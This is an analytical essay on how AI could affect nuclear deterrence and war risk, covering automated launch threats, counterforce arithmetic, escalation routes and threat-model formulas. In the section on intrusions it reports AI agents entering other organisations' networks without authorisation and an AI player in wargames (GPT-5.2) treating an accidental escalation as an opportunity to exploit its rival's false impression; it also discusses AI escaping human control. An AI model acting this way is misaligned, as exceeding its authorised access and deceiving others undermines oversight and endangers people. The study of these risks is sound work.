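Some governments might have a reason to give up human control of nuclear weapons. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe if carrying it out would be suicidal. Strategists compare this to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. Handing a nuclear threat to a machine could make it believable in the same way, because the government could no longer back down.

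Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in three survey experiments in the United Kingdom. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against its troops. In the first survey, 800 members of the public answered questions about a vague version of this threat, then read an explicit threat to use at least one nuclear weapon. About half were told that President Putin would make the final decision, and the rest that an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft.

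After the vague threat, 35% of people thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line. After an explicit threat, 56% thought so, and support for crossing the line fell from 54% to 45%. The effect was stronger when a machine, rather than Putin, would decide whether to use the weapon. People put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher, and 20% strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9% when Putin would decide.

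The first survey stressed that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. A second survey of about 1,060 people and a third of 117 members of Parliament left this out. All three provided some evidence that automated threats are more credible or effective, but Schwartz and Horowitz describe it as somewhat inconsistent.

The surveys also removed doubt about whether the system was switched on, because respondents read that British and American intelligence had confirmed it. In a real crisis, the other side might not know whether it was running or whether someone could still turn it off, and a bluffing government would claim that nobody could.

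The machine could also launch by mistake. In the false-alarm example, a system that launched on a single alarm would be wrong 99 times in 100 in quiet times, and still about 9 times in 100 in the severe crisis. If both sides adopted such systems, an error by either could start a war. Members of the public expected automation to make accidental nuclear use more likely, but the members of Parliament did not. This is worrying because politicians would decide whether to build or defy such a system.

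### Intrusions that nobody ordered

Machines can also make decisions that no one delegated to them. In 2026, AI companies disclosed that some of their agents had entered other organisations' computer systems without authorisation. No government had ordered these intrusions, and they are not known to have caused a military crisis.

Suppose an AI agent from a company in one nuclear-armed state turned up in another's air-defence network during a dispute over an island. The rival government might have sent it, the company might have lost control of it, or a third country might have disguised its own attack. In quiet times, analysts might consider one intrusion in 20 to be deliberate preparation for an attack. If deliberate intruders are ten times as likely as stray agents to reach a military network, the chance that this one is deliberate is about 34%. In a crisis, the analysts might start by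 assuming that one in two is deliberate, and the same evidence would then raise the chance to about 91%.

Known cases of agents escaping control make it more plausible that a new incident is also an accident. But if governments started to pass off deliberate attacks as accidents, real accidents would become harder to believe.

Payne's games contained a similar problem. In 86% of them, at least one accident pushed an action further than the player had intended. Only that player knew it was an accident, so its opponent saw a move that looked deliberate. The player did not always want to correct this impression. After one of its accidents, GPT-5.2 reasoned that the rival might now think it willing to escalate unpredictably, and treated this as an opportunity. A government might also be tempted to stay silent about an accident that had frightened its opponent.

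Generous and colleagues warn that AI-enabled hostile acts below the level of war could turn a minor crisis into a major war without the intermediate steps that leaders expect. They also doubt that deterrence would work against an AI outside human control, because it may not weigh threats as a government does. Threatening the state where an AI company is based could make that state supervise its companies more closely, but it would not stop an AI that had already escaped.

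A government that had truly lost control of an agent would need to offer evidence as well as an apology. It could share the company's records, help to remove the agent, and let the other side confirm that related systems had been shut down. This would go faster if the two governments had agreed beforehand whom to call and which records to hand over. Even so, investigators could need days to trace an intrusion, and a leader who expected an attack within 2 hours would have to decide without their findings.

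The danger would be greatest if the agent had reached the warning network. It could then make the satellite and the radar report the same false attack, so their agreement would no longer make a real attack 99% likely. A leader who knew about the intrusion could distrust both sensors, but would then have no quick way to recognise a real attack.

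## Finding hidden nuclear forces

A leader who doubts an alarm can risk waiting only if enough of the country's nuclear weapons would survive a real attack. Weapons that could survive and be used to retaliate make up a second-strike force. They deter attack because an enemy that destroyed most of them could still lose its cities to the rest.

In his essay for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Fearon explains how nuclear weapons changed the balance between large and small states. Before nuclear weapons, a state could destroy an enemy's cities only after defeating its army, so large states could usually overpower small ones. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion extremely dangerous. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends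 to win. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and a weaker state that cares more can outbid a stronger one. In the bargaining model, a second-strike force keeps the cost of war high whatever happens on the battlefield.

### Submarines, launchers and sensors

Lawfare describes missile submarines as small metal tubes scattered across a vast ocean, hundreds of feet down. Seawater blocks light and radar, so searchers mostly have to listen. If a sensor could hear a submarine 10 km away, a navy would need about 3,200 sensors to watch a million square kilometres at once.

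Mobile missile launchers can drive away after a satellite has spotted them. An intercontinental missile takes 30 to 35 minutes to arrive, according to *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* (2026). In 30 minutes, a launcher moving at 60 km/h could reach any point within 30 km, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres, although roads and terrain would narrow the search.

AI could help find missile launchers by merging radar images, intercepted signals and drone video, so that one sensor can pick up a launcher that another has lost. Lin (2025), reviewing Edward Geist's *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, reports that some experts also expect AI to learn the routines that determine where launchers go. Cheap autonomous vessels could carry thousands of underwater sensors or follow a submarine from its port. But Maas and colleagues note that recognition software needs many reliable images of launchers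 for training, which are hard to collect.

AI could also help a country prevent nuclear retaliation without finding its opponent's hidden forces. Better missile defences could shoot down the weapons that survived a first strike, and a cyberattack on the command network could block the order to retaliate.

### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

A disarming strike has to destroy every weapon that could retaliate, or nearly every one. If an attacker destroys each of N launchers with probability d, independently of the others, then:

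chance of destroying all of them = d^N

If an attacker has an independent 90% chance of destroying each of 10 launchers (d = 0.9), it has a 35% chance of destroying them all. With d = 0.99 and 50 launchers, that chance is 61%, which leaves a 39% chance that at least one launcher survives. A single nuclear weapon could kill hundreds of thousands of people.

To destroy a launcher, the attacker must find it, hit the area before it leaves, and damage it badly enough. If the chances of these steps are 50%, 90% and 90%, the chance of destroying a given launcher, d, is about 0.4, and the chance of destroying all 10 is about one in 8,400. If AI raises the chance of finding each launcher to 95%, d rises to about 0.77 and the chance of destroying all 10 rises roughly 600-fold, to 7%. The strike would still fail more than nine times in ten. Even perfect detection would raise the chance of destroying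 all 10 only to 12%, because the other two steps could still fail.

Missile defence is much more useful after a first strike than on its own. Suppose 50 launchers carry one warhead each, and a defence stops 80% of the warheads that reach it. In a full attack, about 10 would get through. After a first strike with d = 0.9, which would destroy about 45 of the launchers, the chance that no warhead got through would be 36%, compared with 0.5% without the defence. A defence too weak to protect a country from a full attack might therefore still frighten that country's rivals.

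### A failure that all launchers share

These calculations assume that the fate of one launcher does not affect the others. A compromised command network breaks this assumption, because a launcher that never receives an order cannot retaliate, however well it is hidden. *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* stresses that deterrence needs survivable command and control as well as survivable weapons.

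With d = 0.9 and no missile defence, the chance that none of the same 50 launchers retaliates is 0.5%. If the attacker also has a 20% chance of cutting them all off from orders at once, that rises to about 20%. Doubling the number of launchers would make almost no difference, so the country would do better to spend the money on a second way of sending orders.

Fearon replies that an attack on the command network would disable it only temporarily. The attacker would also have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before communications returned. If it managed this only half the time, the overall chance of success would fall to about 10%. He also expects threatened states to isolate their nuclear systems more thoroughly from outside networks and to rely on strong encryption and printed codes.

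The United States has aircraft from which its leaders could keep command after an attack on the ground. It also has procedures that let the president order a launch before incoming warheads explode. The aircraft give leaders more time, but launching quickly makes them more likely to act on a false alarm.

An attack can also fail because of a single error that affects every missile. If there were a 30% chance that decoys had badly misled the software guiding the whole strike, the attacker could be at most 70% sure of success, even with perfect missiles.

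### The case for growing vulnerability

*The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) argues that technology is making it harder to protect nuclear weapons. Counterforce means attacking an enemy's nuclear forces rather than its cities. States have protected these forces by putting them in strong shelters, hiding them and building many of them. Accurate missiles make shelters less effective, better sensors make the forces harder to hide, and cuts in arsenals since the Cold War have left fewer weapons for an attacker to destroy.

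The strongest numbers in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a Belfer Center policy brief, are about accuracy. The brief estimates that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened missile silo in 1985 and has about a 90% chance now. For a 99% chance of destroying one silo, an attacker would have needed 49 warheads in 1985 and would need two now, provided that the warheads fail independently.

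Firing two warheads at each of 200 silos would still leave two silos intact on average, with only a 13% chance of destroying them all. Firing three at each would raise that chance to 82% but require 600 warheads. But a missile escapes if it leaves its silo before the warheads arrive, so vulnerable silos give their owner a reason to launch early.

AI contributed little to this improvement in accuracy, and silo locations are not secret. The evidence on finding hidden forces is mixed. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. During parts of the Cold War, however, the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol, so putting weapons at sea does not guarantee that they stay hidden.

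Lieber and Press conclude that the United States should improve its counterforce weapons and avoid cutting its arsenal. They admit that these weapons could provoke arms races and more dangerous ways of deploying nuclear forces. They accept that a country can still deploy a survivable force, but expect weaker countries with small arsenals to struggle to do so. The formula supports this expectation, since the chance of destroying everything rises quickly as N falls.

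Others expect AI to increase the danger by speeding up research. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues that a successful disarming strike is nearly impossible today, but that AI-assisted research could change this by the mid-2030s. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a blog post by pimpale, adds that more precise weapons would kill fewer people, which could make a strike politically easier to order. Both are forecasts of what AI might help people build, and the new systems would still all have to work together in the same attack.

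### Decoys, deception and countermeasures

Geist thinks an attacker cannot count on better sensors and computers to reveal everything it needs to know. As Lin explains, information about an enemy may come from faulty sensors or deliberate deception. Software needs a theory of which information to trust, and more information of equally doubtful quality cannot provide one.

Like the RAND study of future warfare, Geist argues that combining sensor data can take too much computing time. A good guess may be enough in many battles, as Lin grants, but it helps much less with a disarming strike, because software that found 95% of 50 launchers would still miss two or three.

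The defender also has an advantage in testing because it knows its own forces. It can simulate attacks on them and see which countermeasures work, while the attacker has to guess. Geist therefore expects AI to be most useful to the side that is hiding. According to another review, *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (Karadeniz, 2025), his book also includes the RAND study's "fog of war machines", which there use deepfakes as well.

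Decoys could be a cheap way to protect launchers. Suppose 10 real launchers are hidden among 30 convincing fakes, and an attacker has enough missiles to hit only 20 of the 40. Even if every missile destroyed its target, the chance of hitting all 10 real launchers would be about one in 4,600, and five would survive on average. Hitting all 40 targets would take four missiles for every real launcher. However, the fakes would have to stay convincing, and AI could help the attacker recognise them.

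Fearon applies the same reasoning to AI far more capable than people. A disarming strike would depend on thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody could rehearse it in realistic conditions, so even such a system would struggle to show that its estimate of success was right. A state that feared a strike could use decoys, keep bombers in the air, or hide weapons at sea or inside the enemy's country. If missile submarines became easy to find in the oceans, the state could even put them in a large lake on its own territory, beyond the reach of enemy navies.

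He is equally doubtful about perfect missile defence. Missiles can change course unpredictably, and a state could smuggle in a nuclear device instead of launching one. He has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders, but thinks nuclear weapons might not be the main worry in that case.

These countermeasures would preserve deterrence but carry their own risks. Unauthorized people could get hold of weapons hidden abroad, and crews that need no further contact with headquarters are harder to call back. Fearon accepts that arms races to restore a second-strike capability could bring new dangers, so his argument is more reassuring about a planned attack than about the overall risk of nuclear war.

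Technical work from 2026 mostly supports his view of the present. According to *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems*, it is extremely difficult to imagine an attack that would destroy a large fraction of American nuclear forces, which are spread across hundreds of silos, bombers and submarines. *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile* (2026) reports that experts see no imminent collapse in Russia's ability to retaliate, even though some of its forces have degraded and American missile defences have grown. Russia is nevertheless developing the Burevestnik, whose winding routes could help it avoid radar and interception. Lieutenant General Gainey of the US Army told Congress that deception and mobile launchers would probably make adversaries' missiles harder to destroy before launch.

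A podcast episode, 80,000 Hours' *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence (probably)* (2026), reaches a similar conclusion. The "probably" is sensible, because what protects the large, varied forces of the United States and Russia may not protect a country with a few dozen weapons. Even if Fearon were right in the long run, a defender could also be vulnerable for three years if AI let an attacker develop sensors in two years while the defender needed five to build decoys and new submarines. But the attacker would also need time to build and deploy its sensors, which would shorten that period.

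Some analysts think that even a vulnerable nuclear force deters, because a small chance of retaliation is enough. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from the Japanese defence institute NIDS, describes this optimistic view. If so, an attacker with a 61% chance of success would still hold back in normal times, but it might attack in a crisis if it expected the other side to strike first.

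### Six routes from AI to nuclear escalation

Geist, in *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, argues that AI could greatly affect nuclear stability even if it never made retaliatory forces vulnerable. Maas and colleagues describe six ways in which AI could lead to nuclear escalation:

- A government lets AI authorise launches or choose nuclear targets.
- AI speeds up a conflict, so leaders have less time to decide and may misjudge what the other side's systems can do.
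- AI fails in a system that nuclear forces depend on indirectly, such as the electricity grid or an intelligence database.
- AI-generated disinformation distorts what leaders and the public believe during a crisis.
- Attackers use AI to break into a nuclear command network, or into a conventional system that the victim also uses for nuclear forces.
- Military AI elsewhere upsets the nuclear balance, for instance when naval drones track missile submarines and make a first strike look more attractive.

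They also distinguish four kinds of escalation. Escalation is intentional when a state strikes because it sees an advantage, and inadvertent when wrong information misleads its leaders. It is accidental when human and machine errors cause a launch that nobody properly decided on, and catalytic when a third party provokes two states into fighting each other.

Maas and colleagues present these routes as hypothetical scenarios and do not estimate their probabilities. The first seems the easiest for governments to avoid, and few currently appear interested in automating launch decisions. The routes also overlap. Hacking a power station that supplies a command centre fits both the third and the fifth, so adding up six separate probabilities would count some risks twice.

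### When belief is enough

The second and sixth routes can operate even if the AI does not work. Suppose a leader receives an alarm and thinks it is 60% likely to be real. She may lose her nuclear forces if she waits and the attack is real, but she starts a nuclear war by mistake if she launches and the alarm is false.

Let v be the chance, in her own estimate, that waiting through a real attack would cost her the ability to retaliate. If she considers the two mistakes equally bad, she will launch when:

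0.6 × v > 0.4

She therefore waits if she thinks v is 10% but launches if she thinks it is 70%. The calculation uses her estimate of v, not the true vulnerability of her forces. If she considered an accidental nuclear war twice as bad as losing her forces, she would wait whatever she believed about v. But if the probability that the alarm was real then rose to 80%, she would launch if she put v above 50%.

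This is why Rendall and colleagues warn that unjustified fears of a first strike could still make states quick to attack in a crisis. In the same volume as Fearon's essay, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage goes further, arguing that a state might feel compelled to attack first, even with incomplete information, if it believed a rival was close to an AI that could neutralise its deterrent. Fearon considers a premeditated first strike unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to attack.

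Ordinary military activity could feed such fears. Maas and colleagues point out that autonomous vehicles sent only to watch a rival's nuclear forces might look like scouts for an attack. The rival might respond by moving its weapons out of their bases. *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile* warns that launching that missile early to protect it could also look like preparation for an attack. Each side could then take the other's precautions as proof that an attack was coming.

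False beliefs about vulnerability are hard to correct. A government that wanted to prove it could not find its rival's submarines would have to reveal military secrets, the same problem Japan faced in 1904. A government can also be overconfident, because its navy may not know that an enemy is trailing its submarines. Its leaders would then be more willing to wait when an alarm sounds, but also more exposed to a real attack.

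An analyst therefore needs to estimate both how vulnerable the forces are (v) and how vulnerable their owners believe them to be. AI can change the owners' beliefs much faster than it can change the actual vulnerability. A government that boasted of an AI able to find every submarine could raise its rival's estimate of v without building any sensors, and the rival would then be more likely to launch on a false alarm.

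## Fixed relations and changing inputs in a threat model

AI could make a leader more afraid of losing her nuclear forces, but the relation between that fear and her decision to launch would stay the same. An analyst can treat other drivers of war the same way in a threat model, which is an estimate of how a harm could occur, how often, and how severe it would be. The analyst writes the fixed relations as formulas and the changing inputs as numbers that can be varied.

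A threat model that holds some relations fixed and updates the inputs works only if those relations are in fact fixed. An analyst who treats a changing relation as fixed will get wrong answers, however carefully they measure the inputs.

### Four tests for a fixed relation

To pass the test of cause, a relation must describe one thing bringing about another, not just be true by definition. Gray's claim that all war is political fails because he would not call anything else a war. The rule that wrong strikes equal the error rate times the number of strikes also fails. A model can use that arithmetic, but no event could contradict it. The causal claim behind it, that reviewers with less time catch fewer errors, could turn out to be false.

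The test of history is whether the relation survived earlier shocks, such as the telegraph, aircraft and nuclear weapons. In January 1815, British and American troops fought at New Orleans two weeks after negotiators had signed a peace treaty in Ghent, because the news had to cross the Atlantic by ship. The telegraph ended such delays, yet European leaders in 1914 still misjudged each other badly while exchanging telegrams. Faster messages made information more current, but governments still had reasons to hide their intentions.

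Three shocks are a small sample, and people kept making the decisions after each one. The test of human pace is therefore whether a relation depends on people being slow or present. Mutiny as a check on war fails this test, because it depends on soldiers being there to refuse to fight. The claim that policy controls escalation may also fail, since governments have usually had hours or days to change their minds. The bargaining range is more likely to pass, because an army of machines still costs money and can still lose territory, so both sides still gain from a settlement that avoids the fighting.

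Finally, the test of disproof requires the analyst to write down an observation that would show the relation is false. For the claim that losing a crew provokes more retaliation than losing a drone, that observation might be 20 comparable incidents in which governments retaliated as strongly for lost drones as for lost crews. Without such a statement, an analyst can make a vague relation fit any amount of history.

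The table below applies the tests to the main relations. "Direction" means the likely effect of AI on the risk of war, and the last column gives the test that causes the most doubt.

| Relation | Inputs AI moves | Direction | Strength of evidence | Test most in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clashes stay small when both governments want them to | Decision time; responses that machines launch alone | Up | Good at human speed; none for two powers with comparable AI | Human pace |
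| Bargaining fails when disagreement about the odds exceeds the combined cost of war | Cost of force; secrecy; quality of verification | Mostly up | Strong logic, few measurements | Disproof: nobody sees both sides' private estimates |
| A large, fast power shift tempts the declining side to attack | Size, speed and visibility of the shift | Up | Several historical cases; the AI shift is still a forecast | Disproof: many shifts pass without war |
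| Hurried reviewers who share one source miss more errors | Number of targets; review time; separate checks | Down per decision, possibly up in total | One well-documented air campaign, with official findings still secret | Human pace |
| Fewer expected military deaths make force easier to choose | Soldiers at risk | Up for small clashes | Modest and mixed survey results | Cause |
| Losing people provokes more retaliation than losing machines | Share of forces without crews | Down | Seven wargames, one survey of officers, a few incidents | History |
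| Cheap, accurate weapons let more groups attack | Price; need for trained pilots | Up for small wars | Strong for drones, weak for AI's share | Cause |
| Less time to check an alarm makes a wrong response likelier | Warning time; assessment time; false alarms | Either way | Clear logic, few real cases | Human pace |
| A force that can survive attack discourages a first strike | Real and believed vulnerability | Up, mainly through belief | No nuclear war since 1945; little sign of imminent vulnerability | Disproof: prevented wars leave no record |
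| War sizes follow a heavy-tailed pattern | Chance that a clash grows; upper limit on deaths | Unknown | Two centuries of data, no agreed explanation | Cause |

None of these relations passes every test comfortably. The two bargaining relations come closest, so an analyst can reasonably hold them fixed and concentrate on the inputs. The heavy-tailed pattern is only a starting assumption because it has no established cause.

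The relations in three rows are in doubt because they may depend on events moving at human pace, and this is where AI differs most from earlier inventions. An analyst can keep two versions of these relations in the model. One might have an 80% weight and assume that governments still control escalation. The other, with a 20% weight, would add a term for clashes that grow against both governments' orders.

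Strong evidence for one row also does not support the next. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that each step from a first failure to a catastrophe needs its own explanation. For example, the spread of cheap drones is well documented, but that evidence does not show whether the small wars they contribute to could lead to a catastrophic one.

### From small wars to a great-power war

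Research on AI and war has mostly been about great powers. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, ask whether this focus is justified. They consider all other conflicts, including civil wars, proxy wars and wars between a great power and a smaller state. They test the usual assumption that these conflicts add much less to catastrophic risk than great-power conflict does against the alternative that the two contributions are within a factor of ten of each other. These conflicts could add to the risk by leading to a great-power war, making catastrophic terrorism worse, or making people more likely to lose control of advanced AI.

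Their direct model follows a small war as it grows:

great-power wars = conflicts per year x share that draw in rival great powers x share of those that escalate x (1 - share contained)

The South China Sea is an example of how one step could lead to the next. Chinese vessels regularly confront Philippine ships near a reef called Second Thomas Shoal. The United States has a defence treaty with the Philippines, so a deadly collision could bring American and Chinese forces into direct confrontation. The two governments would then either contain it or go to war.

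The formula's result is best read as the expected number of great-power wars per year. Kempkey and colleagues label it the probability of a great-power war given a smaller conflict, but the formula starts with a yearly rate, and with enough dangerous conflicts the product could exceed 1, which is impossible for a probability.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 60 conflicts in a year and 10% of them draw in rival great powers. Of those six, 2% escalate to a direct confrontation, and governments contain 95% of the confrontations. The result is 60 x 0.10 x 0.02 x 0.05 = 0.006 great-power wars a year, or one every 167 years on average.

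If AI raises the share escalating to 3% and lowers the share contained to 90%, the result triples to 0.018 wars a year, or one every 56 years. The chance of at least one such war in a decade rises from about 6% to about 16%.

Most of the rise comes from the small fall in containment, from 95% to 90%, which doubles the share of confrontations that end in war from 5% to 10%. That change alone would raise the result to 0.012, compared with 0.009 for the higher escalation rate alone.

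Containment is also very hard to measure. Even an analyst who knew the old containment rate was 95% would need to see about 76 confrontations to have a 50% chance of detecting a fall to 90% at two standard errors. The example produces 0.18 confrontations a year at the higher escalation rate, so observing 76 would take more than 400 years.

Rustad describes the 65 conflicts of 2025 as active, so they include wars that began years earlier. If conflicts last six years on average, only about ten of the 60 are new each year. If the 10% that draw in rival powers is a share of conflicts over their whole duration, the calculation should start from ten, and the first result falls from 0.006 to 0.001. Kempkey and colleagues also intend to count only conflicts that could plausibly attract great powers because of alliances, resources or location, so a worldwide total is too high a starting point.

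### What the Cold War record can tell

None of the Cold War's dozens of proxy conflicts led to direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Kempkey and colleagues attribute this to good management of a high risk. From 1977 to 1984, American early-warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms, or nearly three a week. In a study of 58 cases in which a great power had committed to defending an ally, an adversary escalated anyway 41.4% of the time.

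*Stable and Changing Drivers of War in the Age of AI* argues that the superpowers avoided war because they could talk to each other directly, had hours to decide, and recognised each other's nuclear red lines. Loose control over proxies also helped, because a patron could stay out of a fight that its proxy had started. AI could weaken these protections by speeding up decisions, spreading disinformation and tying patrons more closely to their proxies.

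This is plausible, but the figures don't measure the quantities used in the model. Staff dismissed the false alarms long before anyone had to decide whether to launch. The 41.4% is how often adversaries pressed ahead against an ally, which is a much lower threshold than a direct confrontation between great powers. Using it as the escalation rate in the first example would imply a great-power war about every eight years.

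A record of no superpower wars is also weak evidence about the true risk. Suppose the Cold War had 40 proxy wars lasting five years each, or 200 conflict-years. The chance of no great-power war in that time is 82% with the first set of invented rates and 55% with the second. An analyst who first thought both sets equally likely would end up only 60% sure of the safer one.

Even the count of zero escalations depends on whether China was a great power during the Korean War, when Chinese and American troops fought each other for more than two years. If it was, the record contains one escalation in 200 conflict-years. At that rate, the six rival-backed conflicts in the example would produce 0.03 great-power wars a year, five times the first estimate.

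### Indirect effects on great-power crises

A small war can also make great powers more likely to fight over something else. Kempkey and colleagues' indirect model covers this:

great-power wars per year = instability multiplier x great-power crises per year x share of crises that become wars

A multiplier of 1 means that smaller wars have no effect. They could raise it, for example, by changing alliances. Three military governments in the Sahel expelled French forces and turned to Russian paramilitaries, while Armenia moved away from Russia after Azerbaijan's military operation in 2023. Rivals may test a new patron's promises because nobody knows how firmly it will keep them.

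Small wars also let armies test and spread new weapons. In Ukraine, an AI system called Avengers scans drone video and flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea share lessons and parts from the war. Kempkey and colleagues are almost certain that such wars speed up the spread of military AI. They are much less sure that this spread makes great-power war more likely, because cheap drones may favour defenders and arms races do not reliably lead to war.

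This model's output is easy to misuse because it includes the baseline rate of war. If there is one great-power crisis every two years and 1% of crises become wars, the baseline is 0.005 wars a year. A multiplier of 1.2 raises this to 0.006, but only the additional 0.001 comes from smaller wars. Adding the 0.006 from the direct model brings the contribution of smaller wars to 0.007 a year. Adding the two results without subtracting the baseline would incorrectly give 0.012.

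### Verbal probabilities and what they found

Kempkey and colleagues do not put numbers into these formulas. They use a scale of words from British intelligence, which the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out:

| Term | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
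| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95% or more |

Analysts also give a separate rating of high, moderate or low confidence, which describes how sound the basis for the judgement is.

Kempkey and colleagues judge that proxy conflicts are "somewhat likely" to raise the risk of great-power war. That phrase is not one of the seven terms, so it has no agreed range. They think instability between great powers is likely to increase in the longer run. Overall, they expect that more small wars will make great-power war more likely as AI advances, though perhaps only slightly.

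For terrorism, the threat model multiplies the rate of attempts by the share that succeed and by the severity of a successful attack. War zones teach practical skills that manuals and software cannot, so the model treats a higher success rate as highly likely as AI advances. It treats more severe attacks as only a realistic possibility. It also predicts that AI help with planning will increase both attempts and successes. Confidence in both judgements is moderate, but confidence that AI will help separate groups to coordinate is low.

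The evidence is mostly about ordinary attacks. Cartel drone attacks in Mexico rose from five in 2020 to 233 in 2022, but that growth came before the reports of cartel members training in Ukraine. So far, people have carried human skill out of war zones, not AI. The evidence is thinnest on severity, which matters most for catastrophic risk because at ten deaths per attack, it would take a million successful attacks to kill ten million people.

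"Stable and Changing Drivers of War in the Age of AI" offers no formula for loss of control, which it calls its most speculative subject. A government at war might deploy AI before making it safe, or give it wide authority to fill in for lost officials. Outsiders might struggle to notice a failure in a war zone, or to reach the system and shut it down. All of this assumes that smaller states or armed groups obtain very capable AI. Even then, commanders might prefer slower, more predictable systems when a mistake could lose the war.

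Kempkey and colleagues conclude that the usual assumption is poorly supported for great-power war and terrorism, and that loss of control needs more research. They do not estimate the risk from great-power conflict, so how it compares with the risk from small wars remains unknown. Their findings therefore fall well short of showing that small wars are nearly as dangerous.

The ratings also give the direction of a change but not its size. "Likely to increase" would be correct even if the escalation rate rose only from 2% to 2.01%. Suppose there is a 65% chance that AI raises the rate and a 35% chance that it changes nothing. The rating would be the same whether AI would raise the rate by half or tenfold, but the expected rate would be about 1.3 times the old one in the first case and almost seven times in the second.

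### Shared causes and correlated inputs

Five variables appear in both the direct and the indirect model. Kempkey and colleagues recommend studying them first, because a change in any of them could affect several routes to catastrophe:

- Poor information makes a crisis harder to calm and wears away trust between great powers.
- Shorter decision times make accidental escalation more likely, both in a local war and in a great-power crisis.
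- When great powers feel more threatened, they are more likely to join a small war and to distrust each other afterwards.
- The spread of military capabilities strengthens armed groups and shifts the balance between great powers.
- Weaker norms against intervention and the use of force make both outside involvement and escalation easier.

These overlaps make it easy to count one cause twice. In the worked example, an analyst might raise the escalation rate because leaders have less time to decide, then lower containment for the same reason. If less time affects only containment, the right answer is 0.012, and 0.018 is too high. Kempkey and colleagues warn that they may have counted the spread of AI capabilities twice, once under great-power war and once under terrorism. They also leave out how routes could reinforce each other, so their approach could give results that are too high or too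 low.

Safeguards can also fail from a shared cause. Sienicki and Sienicki note that the same institutions and infrastructure may support both preventing a disaster and recovering from it. A cyberattack that cut a hotline between two capitals might also disable the power and telephone networks that emergency services need. An analyst who multiplied the two failure rates as if the failures were independent would badly underestimate the chance of losing both.

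Averages cause a related problem when the most dangerous conflicts are bad in several respects at once. Suppose five of the six rival-backed conflicts each have a 0.4% chance of escalating, and governments would contain 98% of them if they did. The sixth has a 10% chance of escalating and only 80% containment. The averages are still 2% for escalation and 95% for containment, as in the first example, so the formula gives 0.006. Calculating the risk for each conflict separately and adding the results gives about 0.020. Nearly all of that comes from the sixth conflict, so settling it would reduce the risk far more than a slight improvement across all six.

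Inputs can also move in opposite directions. Proxies let a great power pursue limited aims while denying involvement. Russia used proxies this way in eastern Ukraine from 2014, and the sharpest escalation came when it invaded openly in 2022. If AI doubled the share of conflicts that drew in rival powers but made their involvement half as likely to escalate, the expected number of great-power wars would not change.

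Conflicts also affect one another. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Conflicts Between States Highest Level Since World War II*, Israel and Myanmar each had five separate conflicts in 2025, and Rustad warned that spillover makes wider regional wars more likely. Five linked conflicts may give great powers one large reason to intervene instead of five separate ones. They could also all get worse at once, leaving diplomats less time for each.

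### False precision and missing benefits

Intelligence analysts use words such as "likely" rather than numbers partly so that readers do not take a judgement as more exact than it is. But these words can mislead when a chain has several steps. If three steps are each "likely", meaning that each has a 55% to 75% chance if the earlier steps happen, the chance of all three is between 17% and 42%. The whole chain could therefore be "highly unlikely".

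Ranges represent an analyst's uncertainty better than single values do. In the first example, suppose the analyst is 90% sure of each of three ranges: 5% to 20% for great-power involvement, 0.5% to 8% for escalation, and 1% to 25% for the share of confrontations that governments fail to contain. If the three errors are independent and lognormal, which means that they multiply instead of adding, the 90% range for the result is about 0.0006 to 0.056 wars a year, or between one war in 1,600 years and one in 18.

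The central estimate is still 0.006, but the average over all the possibilities is about 0.015 because the cases in which several inputs are high raise it so much. If a shared cause moves all three inputs up or down together, the range widens to between 0.00015 and 0.24. Reporting only the central estimate leaves out both the higher average and the range.

Threat models can also leave out ways AI makes war less likely. Kempkey and colleagues mention several, including better early warning, tools for crisis communication and labels that show where a video came from, but their summary of future effects on great-power war has no entry for a falling risk. If AI raises escalation to 3%, as before, but better crisis tools raise containment from 95% to 97.5%, the result is 0.0045, lower than the original 0.006.

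Countermeasures matter for the same reason. *Strategic competition in the age of AI* (Black, Eken and colleagues, 2024), a study for the British government, found deep uncertainty about the effects of military AI. It concluded that whether the main issues become risks or opportunities depends on how quickly and effectively states adapt. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* goes further, arguing that competition between armies would keep even a perfect AI from winning easily, and that preventive war over such AI should therefore be unlikely if policymakers accept this.

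### From the number of wars to the number of deaths

A yearly rate of great-power wars doesn't measure how many people they kill, so the analyst draws each simulated war's death toll from a distribution. If every great-power war kills at least 100,000 people, and death tolls above this follow the heavy-tailed pattern of past interstate wars, with an exponent of 1.53, then about 8.7% of great-power wars would kill at least ten million. A war that deadly would happen about once in 1,900 years at a rate of 0.006 great-power wars a year, and about once in 640 years at a rate of 0.018.

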